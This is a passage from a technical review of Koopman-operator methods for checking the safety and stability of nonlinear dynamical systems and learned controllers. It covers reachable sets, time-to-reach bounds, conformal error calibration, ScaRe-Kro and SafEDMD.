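| Biological | Safe, wide margin | 261 | 471 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
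| Biological | Safe, narrow margin | 239 | 427 | 179 | 0.46 |
| Steam governor | Safe | 61 | 197 | 183 | 0.12 |
| Steam governor | Unsafe | 78 | 29 | 19 | 0.12 |
| Rössler | Safe | 55 | 181 | 9.5 | 0.55 |
| Rössler | Unsafe | 55 | 175 | 3.5 | 0.21 |

Domain splitting is over 400 times faster than Flow\* when the margin is wide, because it never calls dReal. The advantage shrinks when the margin is narrow, and on the safe steam-governor instance Flow\* is three times faster. Polynomial zonotopes take under a second in every case, and their run time hardly depends on the margin. dReach, another nonlinear tool, did not finish any of the four systems within two hours.

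With random Fourier features, the polynomial-zonotope method took between 0.25 and 3.8 seconds. On the biological system, direct encoding and domain splitting with these features both timed out after two hours, because dReal handles many coupled cosines poorly. The features can still be worth using despite being slower. On the Van der Pol and biological systems, the original observables were more accurate over the benchmark's two time units, but their predictions became very inaccurate when the horizon was extended to ten.

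These comparisons favor the Koopman methods in two ways. Flow\* encloses the trajectories of the real differential equations, while the Koopman tools check a model fitted to simulations of them. Flow\* also covers all times up to the horizon. The Koopman runs checked only multiples of a fixed time step, so they could miss a trajectory that enters and leaves the unsafe region between two checks. The polynomial-zonotope method can cover the times in between, but the benchmark runs didn't use this option.

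### Bounding the time instead of the set

*Time-to-reach Bounds for Verification of Dynamical Systems Using the Koopman Spectrum* (Ding and Deka, 2024) bounds the times at which a trajectory from the initial set could be in the target set, without propagating sets. The target set may be a goal or an unsafe region, and it is unreachable if no such time exists.

The method uses eigenfunctions. In continuous time, an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies φ(x(T)) = e^(λT) φ(x(0)). Suppose λ is negative and φ is positive on both the initial set X₀ and the target X₁. If a trajectory starts in X₀ and is in X₁ at time T, the ratio φ(x(0))/φ(x(T)) equals e^(|λ|T). The smallest and largest values of φ on the two sets limit this ratio, and taking logarithms gives

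(1/|λ|) ln(min φ on X₀ / max φ on X₁) ≤ T ≤ (1/|λ|) ln(max φ on X₀ / min φ on X₁).

Each eigenfunction gives such an interval, and T must lie in all of them. If the intervals have no time in common, no trajectory from X₀ ever reaches X₁.

The running example works the same way in discrete time, with ln(1/λ) in place of |λ|. Two of its eigenfunctions are x1, with eigenvalue 0.9, and x2 − x1²/0.31, with eigenvalue 0.5. The initial set is the same as before, and the target has x1 between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 2 and 3. x1 takes between 3.8 and 7.5 steps to shrink from its initial range to its target range. The absolute value of the second eigenfunction lies between 2.51 and 4.00 on the initial set and between 0.84 and 2.19 on the target, so it takes between 0.2 and 2.3 steps to shrink from one range to the other. The two step intervals don't overlap, so the loop never reaches the target.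 This result holds over an unlimited horizon, and the amount of computation does not grow with the number of steps.

If the intervals overlap, the test is inconclusive. For example, if we lower the target so that x2 lies between 1.2 and 1.5, the intervals overlap from 3.8 to 6.7 steps, but the loop still never reaches the target. In this case the sign of the second eigenfunction proves that the target is unreachable, because it is negative on the initial set, positive on the target, and never changes along a trajectory. For complex eigenfunctions, Ding and Deka use the phase as well as the absolute value, which narrows the intervals further.

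Products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, so there are infinitely many intervals to intersect. Ding and Deka bound them all at once with a few linear programs, whose size grows in proportion to the number of state variables. The sets can have any shape. For a Duffing oscillator and a target made of two separate boxes, the method gave two time windows, 0.82 to 1.44 and 5.01 to 5.93, and simulated trajectories passed through the target twice.

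In one test, a standard linear controller balances a pole on a moving cart near a wall, starting from a single state. With the wall at 1.3, the method allowed a collision between 0.16 and 0.96 time units, and in simulation the pole did hit the wall in that period. With the wall at 1.7, there was no common time, so a collision was impossible. Simulation could have answered both questions, because there was only one starting state. A better test is a 16-dimensional system of eight interacting agents, where each coordinate could start anywhere in an interval of width 0.2. The method ruled out two unsafe regions for this system. Computing the eigenfunction values took 59 seconds, and the linear programs took 0.03 seconds.

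Computing the eigenfunctions therefore takes the most work, and it can introduce errors. The bounds require the true minimum and maximum of each eigenfunction over a whole set, and values computed at finitely many points can miss them. The theory also assumes that the sets lie in the basin of one equilibrium. In most of the tests, Ding and Deka either knew the eigenfunctions in closed form or computed them numerically for a known system. Eigenfunctions fitted to recorded transitions are only approximate. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (Ding and Deka, 2025) extends the method to these approximate eigenfunctions and gives time intervals that hold with a prescribed probability.

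### What a "safe" result proves

A "safe" result proves that the model defined by the fitted matrix and dictionary is safe from the given initial set, but it does not prove that the real closed loop is safe. In *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026) criticize the polynomial-zonotope method because its guarantees cover only the learned model.

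In the benchmarks, the model's error was sometimes larger than the differences the tool was supposed to detect. Bak and colleagues measured the error by simulating from the centre and corners of each initial set. For the Rössler system, the largest absolute error was 0.095 at 40 percent of the time horizon and 0.41 at 60 percent. The check became critical between these two times, and the position of the unsafe boundary differed by only 0.025 between neighbouring instances. In such close cases, a proof about the model does not establish whether the real system is safe. Bak and colleagues say they don't expect guaranteed error bounds for systems known only through data.

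An "unsafe" result is easier to confirm than a "safe" one. It comes with a starting state, and running the real system once from that state shows whether the failure occurs. An inaccurate Koopman model can therefore still be useful for finding failures.

A "safe" result has no such test, and it can be wrong even when the model fits all its data perfectly. Suppose every recorded transition of the clipped loop started where the limit on the action has no effect. EDMD then recovers the same matrix as before with zero error, and the check proves that x2 never exceeds 1.62 in the model. But in the real loop, starting from (1.1, 0.1), x2 reaches 1.61 at step 2, where the limit keeps the policy from pushing back hard enough, and then rises to 1.73. If the unsafe region began at 1.7, the tool would have certified an unsafe loop. To rule this out, the verifier has to enlarge the reachable sets using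 a bound on the model's error that also holds outside the recorded data.

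## When does the checked result hold for the real system?

How much the enlarged reachable sets prove about the real loop depends on where the error bound comes from. Published methods offer three kinds of guarantee:

- A guarantee for every state, given an assumed error bound. If the bound is correct, no trajectory from the initial set leaves the enlarged sets. If the bound is too small, nothing follows.
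- A guarantee with high confidence over the data. There is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the method drew a misleading sample. If it did not, the result holds for every trajectory.
- A guarantee with high probability over random trajectories. At least, say, 99 percent of future runs stay inside the enlarged sets, provided they come from the same distribution as the test runs. The others may go anywhere.

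A robot that makes 10,000 runs will probably never leave its sets if the 1 percent is a risk over the data, but it may leave them about 100 times if the 1 percent is a risk over trajectories.

### Carrying the error as a disturbance

Balim, Aspeel and colleagues (2023), in *Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, add the model's error to the model itself:

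z' = Az + Bu + w, where w can be any vector in a bounded set W.

If W contains the one-step error at every state and action in a region, the real next lifted state is one of those the model allows. A proof that holds for every w in W then holds for the real system, as long as the system stays in that region.

In the clipped version of the running example, the highest x2 in the fitted model was 1.61, but the real loop reached 1.73. The model's error in x2 is zero while x2 is between −10/7 and 10/7, and 0.7 x2 − 1 above that. Suppose we want to prove that x2 stays below 1.8. For x2 up to 1.8, the error is at most 0.26. But if we allow a disturbance of 0.26 at every step, x2 can reach 2.00 at step 2, which is outside the range where that bound holds. Widening the range doesn't help, because the error bound grows too.

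The proof works if we compute a separate error bound for each reachable set:

| Step | Highest x2 | Largest error in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 0 |

After step 6, the action limit no longer has any effect and x2 declines, so the real loop never exceeds 1.73 from any allowed start.

Balim and colleagues also use local error bounds but work backwards from a goal. They look for states from which some choice of actions reaches the goal within k steps, whatever the disturbance. The set they compute, Z, is in the lifted space and has flat sides. Testing a state x means checking whether its lift ψ(x) is in Z, so there is no curved set to enclose.

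One method chooses A and B to minimise the largest error on the recorded transitions, whereas EDMD minimises the sum of squared errors. It then bounds the error at unsampled states using that largest error and a limit on how quickly the error can change between states. For a Duffing oscillator with the dictionary (x, y, x³), computing a ten-step set took 0.41 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, a standard method that needs the system's equations. For a pendulum, the method took 245 seconds with lifting and 953 without, because lifting kept the error small over larger regions and so fewer regions were needed. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis was faster on this system, at 85 seconds.

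The theorem covers every state, but the constants in the experiments are statistical estimates. For the oscillator, the researchers estimated the error bound from 200 samples using extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest observed values. The method also shows only that a suitable action exists, so using it with a trained policy would require checking that the policy's action is among those the method allows.

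Naderi and colleagues compute forward reachable sets on the same principle. They run the fitted model alongside every recorded trajectory and note the smallest and largest error in each state variable at each step. They add these ranges to the model's reachable sets, along with allowances for noise and for gaps between samples. On two simulated systems and a small autonomous car, their sets were tighter over long horizons than those of an existing data-driven method.

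They argue that methods with statistical coverage are not formal methods, because their guarantees are not deterministic. But their own guarantee depends on the slope of the dynamics and the size of the gaps, which they estimate from data. One step in the proof also looks doubtful. If L is the slope limit and d is the largest distance to a sample, the successors of two neighbouring states can differ by Ld, but the method adds only Ld/2 in each direction.

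### When the sample may be misleading

The time-to-reach method depends on the smallest and largest values of each eigenfunction on the initial and target sets. Ding and Deka's 2025 extension allows for two sources of error in these values. The fitted eigenfunction differs from the true one, and evaluating it at finitely many points can miss its extremes.

Random sampling controls the second error. If the logarithm of the eigenfunction's absolute value has slope at most L, all points close to the maximum have values close to it. A large random sample probably includes one of these points. With m eigenfunctions and n state variables, the extremes are accurate to within a tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of sample points is at least

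(V/ω) (2L/ε)ⁿ ln(4m/δ),

where V is the volume of the larger set and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a unit square with L = 1, ε = 0.02, two eigenfunctions and δ = 0.01, this is about 21,000 points. For a ten-dimensional unit cube it is more than 10²⁰. The points are evaluations of a fitted function, which are cheaper than runs of a robot, but the method is still practical only for small systems.

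Each end of a time interval is then wrong by at most

Δ = (ε + η)/|λ|,

where η bounds the effect of the eigenfunction's own error and |λ| is the slowest rate of growth or decay. (Complex eigenfunctions need a similar term for their phase.) To conclude safely that a target is unreachable, one has to widen every interval by Δ at both ends and check that they still have no time in common. In the running example, the two intervals were 1.5 steps apart, so the conclusion would survive any Δ below 0.75.

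Ding and Deka tested the bound on a system with known eigenfunctions and on a Duffing oscillator. In 1,000 trials per setting, the intervals were never wrong by more than Δ, although the theory allowed failures in 1 or 5 percent of trials. On the oscillator, polynomials of degree 8 sometimes did better than higher degrees. They explain that the fitting method improves average accuracy, whereas the interval depends on the worst point. They also revisited the Rössler system, with a target that the loop does not reach. The sets computed by the polynomial-zonotope method overlapped this target, so its result was inconclusive. The spectral method correctly found no possible arrival time.

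The stated probability covers only the sampling error. The method assumes that η is known and the eigenvalues are exact; Ding and Deka leave eigenvalue errors to future work. In their experiments, they obtained L by multiplying a sample estimate by a safety factor. The systems had two or three state variables, and none contained a trained policy.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids these constants by measuring the model's errors on new runs. It makes no assumption about the smoothness of the dynamics, so kinks in the policy do not invalidate it. The user fixes the model, runs the real system K times and gives each run a score, such as the model's largest error during that run. To cover a new run with probability at least 1 − δ, the user takes the p-th smallest score as the bound, where

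p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

If the new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the p lowest is therefore at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

With 100 runs and a target of 99 percent, p is 101 × 0.99 = 99.99, rounded up to 100, so the bound is the largest of the 100 scores. With 98 runs, p would be 99, and the bound would be infinite because there is no 99th score. For a target of 95 percent, 100 runs are more than enough, and the bound is the 96th smallest score.

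The 99 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. As *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains, the coverage from any one set follows a Beta distribution. When the bound is the largest of 100 scores, its true coverage has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being below 99 percent and about a 5 percent chance of being below 97 percent. To be 95 percent confident of at least 99 percent coverage, the user needs 299 runs.

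### ScaRe-Kro

Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, combine conformal prediction with a learned Koopman model. Their method, ScaRe-Kro, computes reachable sets for a robot that follows a reference trajectory supplied by a planner. The procedure is:

1. Collect trajectories from the planner and train an encoder, a decoder and the matrices A and B on them.
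2. Encode the reference trajectory and compute the actions that would follow it most closely in the linear model. Then design a linear controller that corrects deviations. At each step it measures the real state, encodes it, and changes the action in proportion to the difference from the encoded reference.
3. Compute a box around the model's possible states at every step, using a neural-network verification tool called auto_LiRPA.
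4. Run the controller on the real system from random starts near the reference. Compare each run with the model's prediction and use conformal prediction to bound the error.
5. Enlarge each box by that bound.

In step 3, auto_LiRPA bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input, which makes the computed set of outputs somewhat larger than the true one. If both the dynamics and the controller are nonlinear, verifying T steps requires bounding 2T functions in sequence. In ScaRe-Kro, everything between the encoder and the decoder is linear, so auto_LiRPA bounds only those two nonlinear functions for any step, however late.

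The score in step 4 combines errors in different units, so Nath and colleagues divide each error by the largest error for the same step and state variable in a separate set of runs. A run's score is its largest scaled error over all steps and variables. If the chosen score is 1.2, the bound for each step and variable is 1.2 times its largest error in the separate set, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because each run has only one score, the bounds hold for all steps and variables at once with the chosen probability.

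The real state is the model's prediction plus the error. The prediction is in the box for every allowed start, and the error is within its bound in at least 99 percent of runs. In those runs, the whole trajectory therefore stays inside the enlarged boxes.

### What the experiments found

Nath and colleagues tested the method on a unicycle, two models of a quadcopter, and two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One robot, Hopper, has a single leg, and its dynamics change abruptly when its foot hits the ground. The other, Swimmer, is a chain of links that they extended to 28 state variables. Each test used 100 calibration runs.

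| System | State variables | Steps | Target coverage | Observed coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 3D quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 10.98 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21.41 |

For Hopper and Swimmer, the conformal step took nearly all of the time. Computing the model's own reachable sets took 0.39 and 0.59 seconds, respectively.

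High coverage is useful only if the sets are small, since a set containing every possible state would have 100 percent coverage. The average log-volume is −43.0 for the 3D quadcopter and 32.6 for Swimmer. If these are natural logarithms, a typical box is about 0.03 units wide per state variable for the quadcopter and about 3 units wide for Swimmer. Swimmer's boxes are not tight predictions, but it is hard to say what a width of 3 units means for safety because the variables include angles and velocities.

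The bounds can also be calibrated once across many references, which avoids recomputing them for each new one. Coverage is then also averaged over references, and the sets are larger. For the planar quadcopter, the log-volume rose from −21.5 to −5.3, which would make a typical box about 15 times as wide in each variable.

For the 3D quadcopter, verifying the closed loop directly with neural-network tools took 2,153 seconds, about 3,200 times as long as ScaRe-Kro, and gave larger sets than ScaRe-Kro, with a log-volume of −30.3. Part of ScaRe-Kro's speed comes from accepting a weaker guarantee, which allows 1 percent of runs to leave the sets. The slower baseline, an earlier tool by the same researchers, gives a deterministic guarantee.

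Nath and colleagues also tried conformal prediction alone, without the Koopman reachable sets. Even with 1,000 calibration runs, its coverage fell short of the target by up to 5 percentage points, while ScaRe-Kro covered every test run at all calibration sizes. ScaRe-Kro's advantage comes partly from adding the error bound to a box that already allows for every starting state, so it usually covers more than it has to. But the baseline's shortfall is larger than the theory predicts, since true coverage should typically vary by less than one percentage point with 1,000 exchangeable calibration runs. The shortfall is weak evidence against conformal prediction alone because it may reflect a small number of test runs or the way the baseline was set up.

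### Which loop, and which starts?

In the Hopper and Swimmer tests, the planner was a neural policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy only supplied the reference trajectories. Nath and colleagues certified the loop that runs the Koopman tracking controller, so the guarantee would not apply if a user deployed the PPO policy itself, which would react to disturbances differently.

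The Hopper and Swimmer tests checked only whether runs stayed inside the sets. Proving a safety property also requires checking that the sets don't overlap an unsafe region, as Nath and colleagues did with obstacles for the unicycle and the quadcopters.

A guarantee of 99 percent coverage over random starts is an average, so the loop can still fail every time from some starts. On the line x1 = 0, the clipped loop returns to the goal from starts with x2 just below 5, but never from starts with x2 above 5. If x2 is chosen at random between 4 and 5.005, only about 0.5 percent of starts are above 5, so the guarantee can still hold. A calibration set of 100 runs would contain no failing run about 61 percent of the time.

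The guarantee also depends on how often each start occurs. If a change in the task made starts above 5 common, the failure rate could rise to any level without contradicting the original result. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses weighted conformal prediction for such cases, giving more weight to calibration data that resemble the new conditions. The weighting only approximates the right bound, and it can't correct for situations that never occurred in the calibration runs.

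There may be no stable distribution to sample from if an agent is under attack or chooses its own situations. A guarantee for every state is then much more useful, if someone can establish the error bound it depends on.

### Stable on the model, unstable on the robot

A controller designed on a Koopman model can fail on the real system even when the model predicts well. In the check, each lifted state comes from applying the model to the previous one. A real robot instead measures its new state and encodes it again at every step, so the checked closed loop differs from the one the robot runs.

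In *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, Abuduweili and Liu (2026) trained 40 standard Koopman controllers to balance simulated poles and pendulums. All 40 were stable on their models but unstable on the simulated systems. In one example, the model predicted that the pole would recover from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but it fell over.

A one-variable system shows how this can happen. Suppose the closed loop is x' = 0.2x + sin x. Near zero, sin x is almost equal to x, so each step multiplies x by about 1.2 and the equilibrium is unstable. Take the observables x and s = sin x, and suppose that training produced the model

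x' = 0.2x + s,  s' = 0.5s.

The first row is exact, so the model predicts x perfectly one step ahead. But the model's eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.5, so it predicts that every trajectory decays to zero. From x = 0.01, the real system goes to 0.012 and then 0.0144, while the model goes to 0.012 and then 0.0074. The error is in the second row, which does not affect a loss based on one-step state prediction.

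Abuduweili and Liu give a condition that rules this out. Let F be the matrix of slopes of the real closed loop at the target, and J the matrix of slopes of the lifting. If the model's closed-loop matrix A satisfies

AJ = JF,

then for small deviations, lifting and multiplying by A agrees with taking a real step and lifting. Every eigenvalue of F is then also an eigenvalue of A. To see this, suppose Fv = λv. Then A(Jv) = JFv = λ(Jv), and Jv is not zero because the dictionary contains the state. If all eigenvalues of A have absolute value below 1, so do those of F, and the real loop is stable near the target. In the small example, the coefficients in the second row would have to add up to 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the model would then have the eigenvalue 1.2.

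The researchers build this condition into training, using a local linear model fitted to transitions near the target. All 40 of the resulting controllers were stable on the simulated systems. Prediction error would not have identified the unstable controllers. On one cart-pole system, the standard models had an average error of 0.013 over 14 steps, and none of their ten controllers was stable. Models trained with an extra penalty on errors in the lifted state had an average error of 0.012, and all ten of their controllers were stable.

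The condition is exact only if the local fit is exact. Abduweili and Liu also derive a test that allows for errors in the fit, given bounds on the noise and the curvature of the dynamics. All 20 of their controllers were stable, and all 20 passed the test in six data settings, but none passed in a seventh with more noise. Abduweili and Liu estimated the curvature from data, and in a separate check the estimate was large enough in only 80 of 100 cases, so passing the test is evidence of stability but not proof. Stability near the target also does not guarantee that the robot gets there safely.

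ScaRe-Kro's calibration accounts for this difference between the loops because its test runs encode the measured state at every step. A controller that failed would produce large errors and very large sets.

### Certifying the policy itself

No work published in 2026 appears to certify an unmodified neural policy through a Koopman model. The closest methods replace the policy or change its actions. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) uses conformal bounds for a controller designed in the lifted space. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a learned policy but adds a safety filter that uses a Koopman model to correct the policy's actions. The system to certify is then the policy together with its filter.

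The conformal argument does not require a linear controller. One could fit a closed-loop model z' = Az to runs of a PPO policy, compute reachable sets for the model, and calibrate them on further runs of the same policy. The coverage guarantee would then apply to the policy. It is an open question whether the sets would be small enough to prove anything, because the matrix A would have to reproduce the behaviour of the whole network.

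Direct verification has since become much faster, so 2,153 seconds is no longer a good estimate of how long it takes. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a tool that runs on graphics processors and accepts neural networks as controllers, dynamics models, or both. The tool computed reachable sets for a 12-dimensional quadrotor in 0.14 seconds and for a 72-dimensional swarm of six quadrotors in 0.20 seconds. These times are not directly comparable with ScaRe-Kro's because the tasks and initial sets differ, but a Koopman model's speed advantage may now be small or absent for systems of this size.

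Long horizons are still difficult for the direct approach. In Shen and Chou's tests of a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42 percent of trajectories produced infinitely large sets when the horizon was five times its usual length. Splitting the initial set reduced this to 24 percent. Direct verification also needs a model of the environment. If that model is learned, the guarantee applies only to the learned dynamics, and Shen and Chou suggest using conformal prediction to account for the remaining error.

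## Does the model survive a change of policy?

Retraining an agent changes its closed loop, so engineers must refit any model of the form z' = Az. A model of the environment that takes the action as an input should last longer, because retraining doesn't change the environment. But engineers usually fit such a model to logs of an agent following its policy, and those logs may not be enough to determine what the actions do.

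### What closed-loop data leave open

Suppose we record the running example under u = −0.7 x2 and fit x2' = a x2 + b u + x1², with a and b unknown. Since u = −0.7 x2 in every transition, the model reduces to x2' = (a − 0.7b) x2 + x1². The data therefore determine only that a − 0.7b = 0.5, not a and b individually. The table shows three pairs (a, b) that fit perfectly, and the factor by which each multiplies x2 under the old policy and under a new one, u = −0.2 x2.

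| (a, b) | Factor under u = −0.7 x2 | Factor under u = −0.2 x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−0.2, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the first pair is true. Under the new policy x2 no longer decays, and from (2, 1) it climbs towards 22, whereas the second pair predicts a peak of 5.49. More logs of the same kind cannot distinguish the pairs, and all three would have zero error on held-out logs.

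Fitting software may not give a warning either. The pseudoinverse returns the pair with the smallest coefficients, about (0.34, −0.23), in which the action pushes x2 in the wrong direction.

Exploratory actions solve this problem. If the agent plays u = −0.7 x2 + e, with e drawn at random, the next x2 contains the term b e, and the regression can estimate b from it. How much exploration we need depends on the new policy. For a policy u = −k x2, the predicted factor is

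a − kb = 0.5 + (0.7 − k)b,

so an error in b matters in proportion to the distance between the policies. If random disturbances also affect x2, and e has the same spread as they do, 100 transitions give b a standard error of about 0.1. That becomes an error of 0.05 in the factor for k = 0.2, but only 0.01 for k = 0.6. Halving the exploration doubles both.

A nonlinear policy can make the solution unique without any exploration, because u is then no longer a linear combination of the observables. But the solution can still be wrong. Suppose the policy is u = −0.7 x2 − x1², which cancels the squared term, and the dictionary is just (x1, x2). The real loop follows x2' = 0.5 x2, so the regression has one exact solution, a = 0.5 and b = 0. The fitted model predicts that actions have no effect because the policy used them to cancel x1², which the dictionary lacks.

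Retraining also changes which states the agent visits. Starting from (2, 1), the old policy never takes x2 above 5.49, so its logs contain no data for x2 between 5.49 and 22. This doesn't affect an exact model, but an approximate one has an error bound only where there were data. The best fit also changes, as the DMD model's did when we sampled different states.

### Putting the action into the model

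The simplest input model is z' = Az + Bu, with a constant matrix B. In this model, an action changes each observable by the same amount in every state. This is usually false. For example, a speed command v moves a car east by v cos θ, where θ is its heading. If the recorded headings cover all directions evenly and are unrelated to the commands, least squares gives v a coefficient of zero, and the fitted model predicts that driving doesn't move the car east or west.

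Nonlinear observables cause the same problem even when the action is just added to a state variable. If the action drove x1 in the running environment, for example, its effect on x1² would depend on x1. In their overview, Strässer and colleagues conclude that B can be constant if every observable is linear in the variables that the action drives. Control-coherent models achieve this by treating the actuators as a separate subsystem. Other linear input models often work well in practice, but without guarantees.

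A bilinear model adds products of actions and observables:

z' = Az + B₀u + u₁B₁z + ... + uₘBₘz.

With cos θ in the dictionary, the product v cos θ gives the car's eastward motion exactly. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the bilinear form is exact in continuous time, apart from the usual projection error, but only approximate in discrete time. If the car turns by an angle w in one step, the next value of cos θ is cos θ cos w − sin θ sin w, while the bilinear form gives cos θ − w sin θ. For w = 0.1 the difference is at most about 0.005, and halving the time step cuts it to a quarter.

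The bilinear form is harder to check. For a fixed plan of actions, each step is still multiplication by a known matrix plus a known vector, so zonotopes work as before. But when the action depends on the state, the products become nonlinear, and even a policy that is linear in z gives a closed loop that is quadratic in z. A verifier could ignore the policy and allow any action in some range, but the resulting bounds are crude. If x' = x + ux and u can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, the computed set is 6.7 times as wide after 20 steps, even if the actual policy keeps x constant. The bilinear model also needs more data because it has more parameters. With 100 observables and ten actions, A and B together have 11,000 entries, and the bilinear terms add 100,000.

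The third approach, from Korda and Mezić, puts the future actions into the state. The extended state is (x, u₀, u₁, u₂, ...), and each step applies u₀ and shifts the list forward by one. Observables may depend on the entire list, and a practical model cannot track all such observables. Korda and Mezić therefore keep only functions of x and a linear term in the current action, which again gives z' = Az + Bu with a constant B.

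### From an error bound to a guarantee

*SafEDMD* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses an approximate input model to support proofs about the real system, for controllers designed from a bilinear model. The name stands for stability- and certificate-oriented EDMD.

The method avoids the identification problem by holding the action constant within each set of transitions. With m action variables, the user collects m + 1 sets. In one set every action variable is zero, and in each of the others one action variable is held at 1. The environment then has no free input within a set, so ordinary EDMD applies to each one, and the bilinear model interpolates between the resulting matrices. In the running example, the set with u = 0 gives x2' = 1.2 x2 + x1², the set with u = 1 gives the same plus 1, and the difference is the effect of the action. The theory requires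 independently drawn states, which a simulator can provide. On a real robot, holding an action constant may be unsafe, even briefly.

The model's remainder r must then satisfy a proportional error bound:

‖r(x, u)‖ ≤ c_x ‖ψ(x)‖ + c_u ‖u‖.

Here every observable is zero at the goal, x = 0, and the goal is an equilibrium when u = 0. The permitted error therefore shrinks to zero as the system approaches the goal, which can let us prove that the system converges there. Suppose x' = 0.9x + r. If we know only that |r| is at most 0.01, we can prove only that x ends up within 0.1 of zero. If |r| is at most 0.05|x|, every step multiplies |x| by at most 0.95, so x converges to zero. To help the error vanish at the goal, SafEDMD fixes the matrix entries known in advance, which puts the fitted model's equilibrium exactly there.

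The theorem bounds estimation error with probability 1 − δ over the data, like the finite-data bounds it builds on. With d transitions per set and time step Δt, the constants shrink like 1/√(δd) + Δt². The method assumes a proportional bound on projection error. A kernel version bounds the full error with certainty, but it needs one observable per data point.

### The matrix inequality

The next step is to find a controller together with a proof that it works. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is positive everywhere except at the goal and decreases at every step. SafEDMD looks for one of the form

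V(x) = ψ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ ψ(x),

where P is an unknown positive definite matrix. V has to decrease for every remainder r that the error bound allows, since the real system's remainder is one of them.

This condition must hold for every permitted remainder, so it is really infinitely many conditions on P and the controller's gain K, and it contains products of P and K. Two standard steps from robust control make it solvable. The first replaces the product KP with a single unknown L, so that the unknowns appear linearly. The second adds the error bound to the condition with a positive multiplier τ, which covers all permitted remainders at once. The result is a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. A semidefinite programming solver searches for P, L, τ and a few other unknowns that satisfy it.

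The method treats the products of actions and observables as a further uncertainty and limits its size with an ellipsoid in the lifted space, which the user specifies in advance. A second inequality ensures that the certified region, the set of states with V(x) ≤ 1, fits inside the ellipsoid. If the error bound holds in this region, every trajectory that starts there stays there and converges to the goal exponentially fast.

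If the solver finds no solution, the user can try a smaller ellipsoid or a model with a smaller error. The computation grows with the sixth power of the number of observables, so doubling that number multiplies the computation by 64. For the kernel version, going from 10 data points to 1,000 multiplies it by 10¹².

Strässer and colleagues balanced a simulated inverted pendulum using the angle θ, the angular velocity and sin θ as observables. They used 6,000 transitions with a time step of 0.01 seconds and added noise of up to 0.01 to the recorded successors. With δ = 0.05 and c_x = c_u = 0.0003, the fit and the controller design each took less than a second, and the simulated trajectories that started in the certified region converged. A standard linear-quadratic controller, designed on a linear input model fitted to the same data, failed to stabilise the pendulum.

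The constant 0.0003 is questionable. The theorem gives the rate at which the constants shrink, not their values, and 1/√(δd) is about 0.06 here. The value also can't be right for all the sampled states, in which θ ranged from −2 to 10 radians. At 10 radians per second, one step changes sin θ by about +0.1 when θ = 0 and by about −0.1 when θ = π. A linear function of the three observables cannot match both changes and also be right for a pendulum at rest at θ = π. Its error must exceed 0.06 in at least one of these three states, but the bound allows about 0.003 at most. The bound could still hold in a smaller region around the upright position, and the certificate would be valid if that region contained the certified region.

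The method's treatment of the product terms is also disputed. Tang (2026) argues in *Koopman-Lyapunov and Koopman-Riccati Controller Synthesis* that these terms are known, so treating them as uncertain makes the design needlessly cautious and ties it to a region chosen in advance. Strässer, Berberich and colleagues (2024) had already addressed part of this objection in *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees*. To prove that V decreases, they keep the products exact and write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Their approach tolerates larger errors and certifies larger regions, but the computation grows even faster with problem size.

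### When the state cannot be measured

These designs all need measurements of the full state. *Koopman meets input-output data* (Strässer, Berberich and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by replacing the state with the last L actions and the last L measurements. For this to work, any two starting states must produce measurements that differ by at least some fixed positive multiple of the distance between the states, whatever the L actions are.

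The paper also drops the constant-action experiments and accepts data from any trajectory that is varied enough. With N observables and m actions, a trajectory qualifies if the recorded values of the observables, the actions and their products form a matrix of rank N + m + mN. The identification problem in the running example is a failure of this test. Under u = −0.7 x2, the three observables, the action and the three products should give rank 7, but they give only 6 because u is a multiple of x2. The bound on the estimation error has the matrix's smallest singular value in its denominator, so when too little exploration leaves that value close to zero, the bound is too large to be useful.

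A sum-of-squares design, which again assumes a proportional bound on the remaining error, gives a controller that uses only past actions and measurements. The theorem guarantees that the hidden state also converges to the goal from every starting history in a certified region.

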